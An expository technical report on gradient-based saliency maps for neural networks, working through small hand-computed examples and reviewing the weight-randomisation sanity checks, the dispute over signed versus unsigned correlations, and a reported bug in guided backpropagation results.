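# Gradient explanations of neural networks: how they depend on the model's parameters, and what their signs show

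## What is a gradient explanation, and where do the model's parameters enter it?

A gradient explanation is a set of scores, one for each part of an input, that measures how a neural network's output would respond to a small change in that part. For a photograph, the parts are usually pixels, and the scores can be displayed as an image called a saliency map, which is brighter where a small change to the pixel would affect the output more. Engineers use these maps to look for faults in image classifiers. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan suggested in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that a doctor might also use one to see which region of a scan led to a predicted diagnosis.

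Gradient explanations are appealing partly because they are quick to compute. A gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many pixels the image has. A more direct method is to cover parts of the image one at a time and run the network again each time, but Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that this can take hours for a single image.

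A neural network is a function f(x; θ). The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. The parameters θ are the weights and biases, which training adjusts and which stay fixed when the network is in use. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Below, f is the logit of one chosen class unless otherwise stated.

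A neural network's output depends on its input and its parameters, so it has a gradient with respect to each. Gradient explanations use the input gradient, ∂f/∂x, which measures how the output changes when the input changes and the parameters stay fixed. Training uses the parameter gradient, which measures how an output, or a loss (a measure of the network's error), changes when the parameters change and the input stays fixed. Backpropagation computes both gradients by applying the chain rule from the output back towards the input. A gradient explanation uses the parameters' values after training, but no other information from the training process.

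### From a linear model to a ReLU network

The role of the parameters is easiest to see in a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b. Raising feature i by one unit raises the output by wᵢ, so the input gradient is w at every input. The parameter gradient ∂f/∂w, by contrast, is x. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which proposed testing explanations on networks with randomised weights, starts from a linear model with two weights. The input gradient of that model is (w₁, w₂), so any change to the weights changes the explanation.

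Deep networks are not linear, but most are approximately linear near any given input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) use this to justify gradient explanations in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Near a given image, the first-order Taylor expansion approximates the network with a linear function whose coefficients are the entries of the input gradient at that image. The gradient therefore plays the role that w played in the linear model. However, each image now has its own coefficients, which have to be calculated through the network's layers because they can't be read directly from θ.

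For networks built from ReLU units the calculation has a neat form. A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum on if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. Its slope is thus 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Write Wₗ for the matrix of weights into layer l, and Mₗ for a diagonal matrix, the mask, with a 1 for each unit of that layer that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Let v be the list of weights that lead from the last hidden layer into the chosen logit. With n layers of weights, the chain rule gives

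∂f/∂x = W₁ᵀ M₁ W₂ᵀ M₂ ⋯ Wₙ₋₁ᵀ Mₙ₋₁ v

which is, apart from the treatment of the last layer, the formula in *When Explanations Lie* (2020) by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf. It is best read from right to left. The backward pass starts with v, deletes the entries of units that are off, multiplies by the transposed weight matrix to get down one layer, deletes again, and carries on until it reaches the input. Convolutional layers, the usual building blocks of image networks, fit the same formula, because a convolution is a matrix multiplication with many repeated entries.

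Ancona and colleagues write the chain rule as a sum over paths, an equivalent form that is often easier to think with. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the sum of the contributions of all paths from input feature i to the output. In a ReLU network, a path contributes the product of the weights along it, or zero if any unit on it is off.

The parameters therefore affect the gradient in two ways. The weights are factors in the product, and the parameters also determine which units are on, and so which factors remain. Biases do not appear in the formula, but a bias can change a mask by pushing a unit's sum above or below zero. This analysis applies to the true gradient. Some popular methods alter the backward pass, such as guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU, and their dependence on the weights needs a separate analysis.

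### A network small enough to do by hand

Take two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)

f = 2h₁ + h₂

At the input x = (2, 1), the hidden units have the values 4 and 5, both are on, and the output is 13. Two paths lead from x₁ to the output. The path through h₁ contributes 1 × 2 = 2 and the path through h₂ contributes 3 × 1 = 3, so ∂f/∂x₁ = 5. For x₂, the paths contribute 2 × 2 = 4 and −1 × 1 = −1, so ∂f/∂x₂ = 3 and the input gradient is (5, 3). Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.01 increases the output from 13 to 13.05, which matches ∂f/∂x₁ = 5.

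If we change the sign of the second output weight, so that f = 2h₁ − h₂, the output drops to 3. The contributions from paths through h₂ change sign and the others stay the same, so the gradient goes from (5, 3) to (2 − 3, 4 + 1) = (−1, 5). After changing this one weight, x₁ goes from having the strongest upward effect on the output to having a slight downward effect, and x₂ now has the strongest upward effect. The masks don't change, because an output weight cannot switch a hidden unit on or off, so the whole change in the gradient comes from the factors.

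Changing a weight can change the gradient through the masks. If we return the output weight to 1 and change the 3 in h₂, a first-layer weight, to 0, the second unit receives 0 × 2 − 1 = −1 and turns off. Only the paths through h₁ are left, and the gradient is (2, 4). The derivative for x₂ rises from 3 to 4, even though the changed weight was on x₁, because turning off the second unit also removes the path from x₂ through it.

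A gradient can depend on parameters in every layer and still, at a particular input, not depend on many of the individual weights. At this input h₂ is off, so its output weight could be 1, −1 or 1,000 and the gradient would still be (2, 4). The same weight would affect the gradient at an input where h₂ is on.

### The standard methods

Researchers have rarely been content with the raw gradient, and most of the common alternatives start from it and add something.

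**Gradient × Input** multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. An example from Ancona and colleagues shows how much this product can differ from the raw gradient. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, and the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds far more capital in the second investment. Gradient × Input gives $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final capital comes from the first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of small changes from the current input, while the product measures contributions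 relative to zero. Multiplying by the input also means that a feature whose value is zero gets a score of zero, whatever the weights are.

**Integrated Gradients** (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

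The baseline x′ stands for the absence of a signal; for images it is often all black. IG averages gradients along the path from the baseline to the input because a network's response can level off. In the IG paper's example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is Gradient × Input, even though the output is higher than at x = 0. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second, so its average is ½ and IG gives 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. In general, the IG scores for all features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

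For a linear model the gradient equals w all along the path, so its average is w and

IG(x) = (x − x′) × w

feature by feature. With a zero baseline this is Gradient × Input. Adebayo and colleagues print the result with an extra factor of one half, which is a slip: their derivation integrates wα where it should integrate w. Completeness is enough to catch it. In the investment example the scores have to add up to the predicted $115,000, and with the extra half they would add up to $57,500. The slip does no harm to their experiments, since a constant factor changes neither the ranking of the features nor the look of a normalised map.

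Integrated Gradients (IG) can correctly produce a factor of ½ when the gradient grows along the path from the baseline to the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the example f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path, and IG gives each feature ½. Gradient × Input gives each feature 1, a total of 2 for an output of 1.

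**SmoothGrad** averages the gradient over n copies of the input, each with a little random noise εⱼ added:

(1/n) × Σⱼ ∂f(x + εⱼ)/∂x

Raw gradient maps of image networks look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the derivative for a single pixel can change sharply between two images that no person could tell apart. SmoothGrad aims to reduce the speckle by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image. Smilkov and colleagues settled on noise of about 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little further change beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye because there was no known right answer to compare them with. On a linear model, SmoothGrad returns w, because the gradient is the same everywhere. Sarpong and Commey note that on other networks, the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a blurred version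 of the model. This does not hold if the absolute values are averaged instead.

**Grad-CAM** stops the backward pass early. It works with the feature maps A¹, A², … of a convolutional layer, normally the last one. Each feature map is a coarse grid that records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The method averages the derivative of the logit over the Z positions of each grid, uses that average as the weight of the grid, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero:

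Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ aₖAᵏ), with aₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) applies the final ReLU to keep only the regions that count in favour of the class. The parameters enter differently here, with those of the later layers acting through the derivatives and those of the earlier layers acting mainly through the feature maps. The resulting map has low resolution, with a grid of 14 by 14 for the networks VGG and AlexNet.

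### Signed gradients and early saliency maps

Input gradients have been used to explain single decisions since at least 2009, when Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues wrote *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, a paper about classifiers in general that was published in a journal in 2010. For a classifier with two classes, they interpreted a positive entry in the gradient to mean that a small increase in the feature would raise the probability of the positive class, and a negative entry to mean that it would lower it. The absolute value is the amount of influence. One of their examples sorts iris flowers into the species *versicolor* and "other". The explanations for two of the "other" species point in opposite directions because *setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *virginica* has larger ones, a difference that would be lost without the signs.

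Simonyan and colleagues brought the idea to deep image networks four years later, and made two choices that stuck. They differentiated the logit, where Baehrens and colleagues had differentiated a probability. The choice affects which parameters take part. For the probability p₁ of class 1, the chain rule gives

∂p₁/∂x = p₁ × (∂f₁/∂x − Σₖ pₖ ∂fₖ/∂x)

so the output weights of every class enter the map, whereas the gradient of the logit f₁ involves only the output weights of class 1. A probability can also rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall, which is why Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits in a companion technique that generates an image typical of a class.

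They also chose to score each pixel in their saliency maps by the absolute value of its derivative, using the largest of the values for red, green and blue in a colour image. They wanted to find the pixels that need the least change to affect the class score the most, so the direction of the change didn't matter. The maps located objects surprisingly well. With some further image processing, they reached an error rate of 46.4 per cent in a 2013 contest for finding objects in photographs, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, even though the network's training data didn't include the objects' locations. This is good evidence that the high-scoring pixels tend to lie on the object, but weaker evidence that the map describes how the network reached its answer.

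Absolute values also hide some changes to the model. If we reverse the signs of both output weights in the small network above, so that f = −2h₁ − h₂, the output changes from 13 to −13. The gradient changes from (5, 3) to (−5, −3), but a map of absolute values shows 5 and 3 in both cases.

For any of these methods, we can ask whether the map depends on the model's weights and whether it describes the model's behaviour. The literature has not always separated these questions. The first includes which layers' weights affect the map, and whether they affect its signs, its sizes or both. Adebayo and colleagues argue that a map must depend on the weights to be useful for debugging, because the parameters encode what the model has learned. But a map can depend on the weights without describing the model's behaviour. For example, a program that used the weights as the seed for a picture of random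 noise would produce a new picture after every change to the model, but would explain nothing.

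## What happens to the maps when a trained model's weights are replaced by random ones?

The most direct way to test whether a map depends on a model's weights is to replace the weights with random numbers and compute the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing and classifies images no better than chance. If its map still looks like the trained network's map, training contributed little to the map. Adebayo and colleagues published this randomisation test in two 2018 papers, in which they reached rather different conclusions about the plain gradient.

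Every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that leave its maps unchanged, and an invariance matters only if it conflicts with the map's purpose. A map that stays the same when the learned weights are replaced by random ones can't help with debugging, but it might still be somewhat useful to someone who only wants to know what the architecture picks out in an image. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, and Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient.

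### How the tests work

Cascading randomisation replaces a trained network's weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputes the map after each step until nothing learned is left. Adebayo and colleagues did this to Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, in 17 steps, one for each block of the network. They replaced the biases and normalisation variables along with the weights. They drew the new values from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

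In a cascade, a change in the map at the tenth step could come from randomising the tenth block or from the combined effect of randomising all ten. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also randomised one layer at a time, keeping the others at their trained values, to see which layers a map depends on.

A companion test randomises the training labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of a training set, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained a network until it matched the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images. A large network can do this by memorising the images, although it then does no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers compared this network's maps with those of a network of the same design trained on the correct labels. If a map for a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned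 diagnoses instead, the map cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses. One reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper was not fully convinced, because the features that help a network classify an image might also help it memorise the image.

All these tests need a measure of how similar two maps are. The simplest is the Spearman correlation, which compares the rankings of the pixels. If dᵢ is the difference between pixel i's ranks in the two maps, and there are n pixels and no ties, then

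ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose one map ranks four pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3. Each rank differs by one, so the squared differences sum to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

### The first results

In the earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested Inception v3 as well as two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They took 200 images from each dataset, drawing the ImageNet images from ten very different classes. After each step of the cascade, they computed the Spearman correlation between each image's original map and its new one, then averaged the correlations across images.

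The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, did not change. Neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel. For the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the correlation fell at first, but then changed surprisingly little as the cascade randomized the middle layers. The two MNIST networks behaved similarly. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that random and trained networks produce explanations that are similar both visually and numerically.

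They conjectured that the architecture was responsible. They split the network into lower layers g, with parameters γ, and upper layers f, with parameters θ, so that the output is f(g(x; γ); θ), and hypothesized that an explanation is proportional to some function of g(x; γ) alone. The upper layers would then affect at most the scale of the map. On this view, the lower layers of a convolutional network also pick up much the same simple patterns whether or not they are trained. There was some evidence for this, since a simple linear classifier does surprisingly well on features from convolutional networks with random weights. Earlier researchers had used one on features from a small random network to get the error on MNIST down to 2 per cent.

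The first part of the hypothesis can't be right for the plain gradient, though. In the earlier two-unit network, changing one output weight changed the gradient's direction, not just its scale. Large networks could still come close to the hypothesis, and only experiments can show whether they do. But the workshop paper measured similarity in only one way, and Sundararajan and Taly soon objected to how it had treated signs. Adebayo and colleagues expanded the work in response, and the workshop paper now carries a note that the later paper supersedes it.

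### Which methods passed

In the later paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM and added Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes. They used four measures of similarity instead of one. Two were Spearman correlations, one computed on absolute values and one with the signs kept. The third was SSIM, which compares images patch by patch. The fourth was the correlation between the two maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions in which brightness changes in each part of a picture. (These gradients are computed from the picture, not the network.) As a check, they compared real maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and every measure averaged within 0.005 of zero.

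The plain gradient and Grad-CAM both passed: their maps changed clearly as the cascading randomization moved down through the layers, and also changed when the network was trained on shuffled labels. This largely reverses the workshop paper's conclusion about the gradient. Grad-CAM's result was less clear, because its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed near the top, clustered with those of the two methods that failed, possibly because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth.

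Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed this test. According to the published paper, their maps did not change however many layers the cascade randomized, and barely changed when any single layer was randomized alone. Training on shuffled labels changed the guided backpropagation maps somewhat, but for a network trained this way on digits, the map still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and an analyst could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

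For Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the values. In their maps of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. The maps also stayed similar as measured by SSIM, HOG and the Spearman correlation of absolute values. When the signs were kept, however, the Spearman correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, and on this measure the two methods were indistinguishable from the plain gradient. In the label test, too, many signs changed but the shape of the digit remained.

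The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. To show this without a network, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an ImageNet photograph, pixel by pixel, by each of two sets of random numbers and compared the products. The products were similar even when the random numbers were very different. So a method that multiplies a noisy gradient by the image may mostly return the image. A reviewer of their paper thought the effect had more to do with zero being a special value. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, which has the value zero, so their scores are zero whatever the gradient. That makes some sense for digits, where black means no stroke, but the reviewer saw no reason to treat black as special in a photograph.

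### The resemblance to an edge detector

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply, using no model and no training data. Adebayo and colleagues ran one on photographs of a junco, some corn and a terrier, and compared the results with saliency maps for Inception v3. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants looked the most like the edge detector's output, and these were also the methods that failed the tests. Judging maps by eye can therefore be misleading. A picture of an object's edges nearly always includes the parts a person expects to matter, so it looks like a plausible explanation of the prediction even though no model was used to make it.

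Adebayo and colleagues also gave a reason why edges appear. Take a network with a single convolutional layer that slides a 3 × 3 filter w over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative of the output with respect to pixel (i, j) is

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. (The exact order of the filter weights depends on the convention for convolution.) In a uniform region, the units around every pixel are on or off in the same pattern, so every pixel gets the same derivative. Near an edge the pattern changes, and so does the derivative.

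The gradient of an untrained filter can still show an edge in the image. Take a row of pixels with values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, continuing with the same values on both sides, and an arbitrary filter that adds each pixel to its left neighbour and subtracts its right neighbour. The only unit that turns off is the one centred on the last 1, where the sum is 1 + 1 − 5 = −3. The gradient along the row is 1, 0, 0, 2, 1, 1, which is constant except around the edge.

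These numbers are the plain gradient, however, and they depend on the filter. A different filter would give different values at the edge, and perhaps a different sign, so a map can look like an edge drawing and still depend on the weights. One reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper pointed out that a one-layer convolutional network is more or less an edge detector with some pooling, so a map of edges could be a correct explanation of it. Another noted that the maps also showed many parts of the bird that were not edges. The maps' resemblance to edge drawings is suggestive, but the randomisation results are much stronger evidence against guided backpropagation.

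### A bug in the guided backpropagation maps

Part of that evidence turned out to be wrong. The published result was that guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when every weight in the network was random. This should have looked odd, because the last step of the method's backward pass multiplies by the transposed weights of the first layer, as ordinary backpropagation does, so new random weights in that layer ought to change the map. The result for Guided Grad-CAM was even odder, because that map is a product of two factors, and one of them, the Grad-CAM map, had changed with the weights.

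One reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' submission noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps beside them, including in a corner where the Grad-CAM score was zero. The reviewer also thought the paper misdescribed guided backpropagation and asked whether the implementation was correct.

Two years later, Sixt and colleagues ran the cascade themselves and got different maps for guided backpropagation. They confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps of both methods identical when the early layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues have since posted a correction alongside their code, in which they say that guided backpropagation is still invariant to the weights of the higher layers, but that its map becomes distorted once the lower layers are random. They add that even the map from a completely random network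 still looks a lot like the input image, and they consider the paper's overall findings unchanged.

That seems fair for guided backpropagation, as long as the claim names the layers, because the method depends mainly on the weights of the early ones. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16, another image classifier, the method's maps stayed the same because of its rule for negative values. This is enough to disqualify the method for most purposes, since the last layer decides which class gets the highest score. The verdict on Guided Grad-CAM is less certain, because the correction does not discuss it separately. One example from the 2018 paper also needs caution, because it uses a fully random network, the case in which the bug mattered. The example showed guided backpropagation maps of a hand X-ray from two networks, one trained to estimate the patient's age and one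 with completely random weights, and the two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

The results for the gradient, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input do not depend on the faulty code.

### Results on other networks

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports the main division between methods. Every method that left the gradients unmodified during backpropagation was sensitive to random weights, and the Spearman correlation with the original maps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. These methods included a version of Integrated Gradients that omits the final multiplication by the input. Its sensitivity is consistent with the explanation for the earlier mixed results, because without that multiplication the map contains no copy of the image that could remain after the weights are randomized.

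The choice of similarity measure can change the result. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied the test to SplitLRP, which uses its own rule for the backward pass, by randomising the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16. The maps barely changed according to Spearman and HOG similarity (about 1.00 and 0.99), but SSIM fell to around 0.5. SSIM alone would have made SplitLRP look fairly sensitive to the weights. In the 2018 experiments, SSIM may have erred in the opposite direction, by making Grad-CAM look insensitive.

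Maps can also stay similar when the calculation behind them changes almost completely. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats the backward pass as a random walk from the output to the input, and compares the routes of the walks as well as the finished maps. On a vision transformer, a type of image network, one modified backpropagation rule gave a map whose score sizes still had a Spearman correlation of about 0.45 with the original's after every layer had been randomized. Yet among the walks that reached the input, the trained and random networks shared almost no routes. In this case the weights do affect the backward calculation, but much of their effect disappears when the method adds up the routes into one score per pixel.

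Similarity between the trained model's map and a random network's map is hard to judge without a baseline. The 2018 comparison with noise helps only a little, because two maps of the same photograph may be alike just because they share the photograph. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of graph-based models of the Earth system, uses a better baseline, the similarity between maps from different random networks. For a forecast of Hurricane Laura, the trained model's Integrated Gradients map was always less similar to the random networks' maps than those maps were to one another. The study does not use the Spearman correlation, because most scores in these models are almost zero and would inflate it. Gradient × Input also did well, and the maps looked almost nothing like the input data, so the problems these two methods had with photographs and digits do not occur with every kind of input.

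## How did dropping the signs make attributions look independent of the weights?

The 2018 workshop paper that found similar maps for trained and random networks took the absolute value of every attribution before comparing the maps. In a reply, *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the similarity to this step and to the large number of black pixels in the test images. Both had helped to devise Integrated Gradients (IG), one of the methods that did badly, so they had a stake in the outcome. But their case is based on a repeated experiment and some simple properties of rank correlation, and it holds up well.

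### The same maps with and without signs

Sundararajan and Taly used one of the workshop paper's designs, a convolutional network with three hidden layers trained on MNIST digits. They randomised it from the output layer down to the first convolutional layer and computed IG maps for 50 randomly chosen digits with a black image as the baseline. When they took absolute values, the Spearman correlation between the trained and randomised networks' maps stayed near 1, as Adebayo and colleagues had found. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.0.

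Four pixels are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose they have brightness 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1) in one network and (1, 1, −1, −1) in another. Gradient × Input gives these attributions:

(4, −3, 2, −1) and (4, 3, −2, −1)

Ranked from lowest to highest, the scores in the first map have ranks 4, 1, 3, 2, and those in the second have ranks 4, 3, 1, 2. The differences are 0, −2, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 8, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. With absolute values, both maps become (4, 3, 2, 1) and the correlation is 1. Both maps are then identical to the image, so they contain no information about either network.

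Taking absolute values can even hide a complete reversal of the model's output. A model f and its negation −f have identical unsigned maps, as the small network did before and after its output weights were reversed, but their signed maps have a correlation of −1. Any change that raises one model's output lowers the other's. If a classifier chooses between two classes by checking whether f is positive, replacing f with −f makes it misclassify every case it used to get right.

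### Black pixels agree whatever the network

The other cause was the black background. With a black baseline, IG gives every black pixel a score of zero, and nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Two networks' IG maps of the same image are therefore identical at roughly 600 of its 784 pixels, whatever the networks have learned.

In an unsigned map, zero is the lowest possible score. The black pixels tie for the bottom of the ranking in both maps and the pixels of the pen stroke fill the top, which already produces a strong correlation. Suppose a fraction z of the pixels score zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated. In a large image where tied pixels share their average rank, the Spearman correlation works out as

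ρ = 3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

This is 0.86 for z = 0.5 and 0.98 for z = 0.8. Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect by simulating pairs of random positive vectors with 784 entries. When the vectors shared zeros in half their positions, the correlation was above 0.8. So we should expect a correlation near 1 on MNIST from two unrelated networks.

In a signed map, the black pixels' scores of zero rank between the negative and positive scores. If there are about as many negative scores as positive ones, the black pixels have average rank and contribute nothing to the correlation. Keeping the signs therefore deals with both problems, which is why the signed correlation could reach 0.0 even though Sundararajan and Taly had left all the black pixels in.

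The workshop paper's results for the plain gradient and for ImageNet need an explanation other than the black pixels. The plain gradient isn't multiplied by the input, so it can be large at a black pixel, and few pixels in an ordinary photograph are exactly black.

### Why the unsigned correlation levels off near 0.4

Sundararajan and Taly also took absolute values but counted only the pixels that were not black. The correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, then levelled off at about 0.4.

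Their explanation is that once the output layer is random, the gradient is effectively random too, so the map is close to the image multiplied by a random vector. To check this, they calculated how similar two such products are when they share an image but use different random vectors. The average unsigned correlation on the non-black pixels was 0.424 (99 per cent confidence interval 0.413 to 0.437), roughly the value at which the real network's curve had levelled off.

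Logarithms show where this correlation comes from. Let x be the brightness of a pixel, and let u and v be its entries in the two random vectors. Then

log |xu| = log |x| + log |u|

log |xv| = log |x| + log |v|

and both sums contain log |x|. If log |x| has variance V across the pixels, and log |u| and log |v| are unrelated to it and to each other and each have variance U, then the correlation between the sums is V / (V + U). The Spearman correlation uses ranks, so its value will differ somewhat, but it depends on the image in the same way. If every pixel of a pen stroke were equally bright, V would be zero and so would the correlation. Strokes in MNIST are grey at the edges, and the grey pixels tend to get low scores in both maps. When we keep the signs, the shared brightness no longer creates a correlation, because u and v are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign.

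For these digits, then, an unsigned correlation of about 0.42 means that two maps have nothing in common except the image, though anyone who measures from zero would mistake it for moderate agreement. Adebayo and colleagues later compared real maps with pure noise and found a similarity near zero, but their check doesn't reveal this problem because they didn't multiply the noise by the image.

### The limits of the reply

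Sundararajan and Taly also criticised the pictures. When they drew positive and negative scores in separate colour channels, parts of an 8 switched from positive to negative as they randomised the network. Judging a few digits by eye, they thought the trained network's scores seemed to cover whole strokes, while those of the randomised networks looked disjointed.

They also pointed out that the pictures hide a change of scale. The IG scores add up to the change in output from baseline to image, and this total approached zero as the randomisation went on. Each picture stretches its scores to fill the available range of brightness, so tiny scores look as bold as large ones. I would not read much into the shrinking total, since the new weights had a standard deviation of only 0.01, and weights that small shrink a network's output anyway.

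In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues accept that normalising a map hides this total, but argue that it would not affect how people see the picture.

In their reply, Sundararajan and Taly tested only IG, and only on MNIST, although they suspected that the same problems affected other methods and tasks. They claimed only that the workshop paper had not shown explanation methods to be untrustworthy, not that the methods are trustworthy. They also agreed that the pictures needed more work, because people who use these methods on images look at the pictures and not at the numbers.

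### How the later paper took up the criticism

In *Sanity Checks*, Adebayo and colleagues responded by reporting correlations both with and without signs. For IG and Gradient × Input, the signs changed almost at once while the bird's outline remained. This result extended Sundararajan and Taly's main finding to photographs and to a much larger network.

The workshop paper had concluded that explanations hardly depend on the weights. The later paper concluded instead that, for these two methods, a person looking at the maps may be unable to tell apart two networks with very different weights. An unsigned correlation is reasonable evidence for that, at least when the person is looking at an unsigned map. A doctor whose software displays only absolute values can't use the signs to tell the networks apart, even if the signed correlation between their maps is zero.

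In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) say the 2018 tests used unsigned attributions, and suggest that this may have skewed some of the results. Their description fits the workshop paper but not *Sanity Checks*, which also reported signed correlations. Adebayo and colleagues also computed SSIM and HOG similarity without taking absolute values, and the IG and Gradient × Input maps still scored as similar on both measures after randomisation. So dropping the signs can't fully explain the results on photographs.

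Neither measure is a good test of signs, though. The HOG software that Adebayo and colleagues used records the orientation of an edge but ignores which side is brighter, so a map and its exact reverse get the same description. SSIM has a problem with blank areas. For two patches A and B, it multiplies a factor that compares their averages by a factor that compares their patterns:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

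Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in each patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both patches are almost blank, C outweighs the other terms and the result is close to 1. The factor for the averages behaves the same way. Large areas of near-zero scores can therefore raise SSIM, much as the black pixels raised the unsigned correlation.

Multiplying by the image also matters. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* compared ordinary IG with a version that omits this step. When the layers of an Inception network were random, the SSIM scores were about half as high without the multiplication. In a test with shuffled MNIST labels, the ordinary maps still followed the shape of the digit, while the maps made without the multiplication looked random. The paper recommends computing both versions to see how much of a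 map's structure comes from the input.

### Why the size survives and the sign does not

The chain rule explains why the signs change at the very first step of the cascade. Let hₖ be the units of the last hidden layer and vₖ the weights that lead from them to the logit. Then

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σₖ vₖ × ∂hₖ/∂xᵢ

Suppose we draw new output weights from a distribution that is symmetric about zero, such as the normal distribution. Any weights v are then as likely as −v, which gives the opposite gradient. Each nonzero derivative is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its sign in the trained network, so the expected signed correlation with the trained network's map is zero. The same is true of Gradient × Input and IG, whose scores also change sign when the output weights do.

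The sizes have no such symmetry. If the new weights are independent and have standard deviation s, the derivative for pixel i has standard deviation

s × √(Σₖ (∂hₖ/∂xᵢ)²)

The square root depends only on the image and the layers below the output, which still have their trained weights at this point. If the hidden units hardly respond to a pixel, the derivative for that pixel will be small for almost any v. Binder and colleagues saw this in the image classifier VGG-16 after randomising everything above layer 12. A modified backpropagation method still gave scores near zero to a lake surface and some grass, while features such as the outline of a fish still stood out.

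In the small network from the start of this report, the hidden units have gradients (1, 2) and (3, −1) at the input (2, 1), so the square root is √10 ≈ 3.2 for x₁ and √5 ≈ 2.2 for x₂. With normally distributed output weights, the derivative for x₁ is the larger in absolute value, as it was with the original weights, in about 61 per cent of draws. Each derivative is positive in only half of the draws.

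This symmetry makes an average signed correlation of 0.0 less impressive. Any method whose scores change sign when the output weights do will have an expected correlation of zero after the first step, even if it is useless as an explanation. Individual correlations of 0.9 and −0.9 could also average to zero, so the spread of the results is more informative. *Investigating sanity checks* plots this spread for IG. On images, the correlations were close to zero and varied less than in the same test on text.

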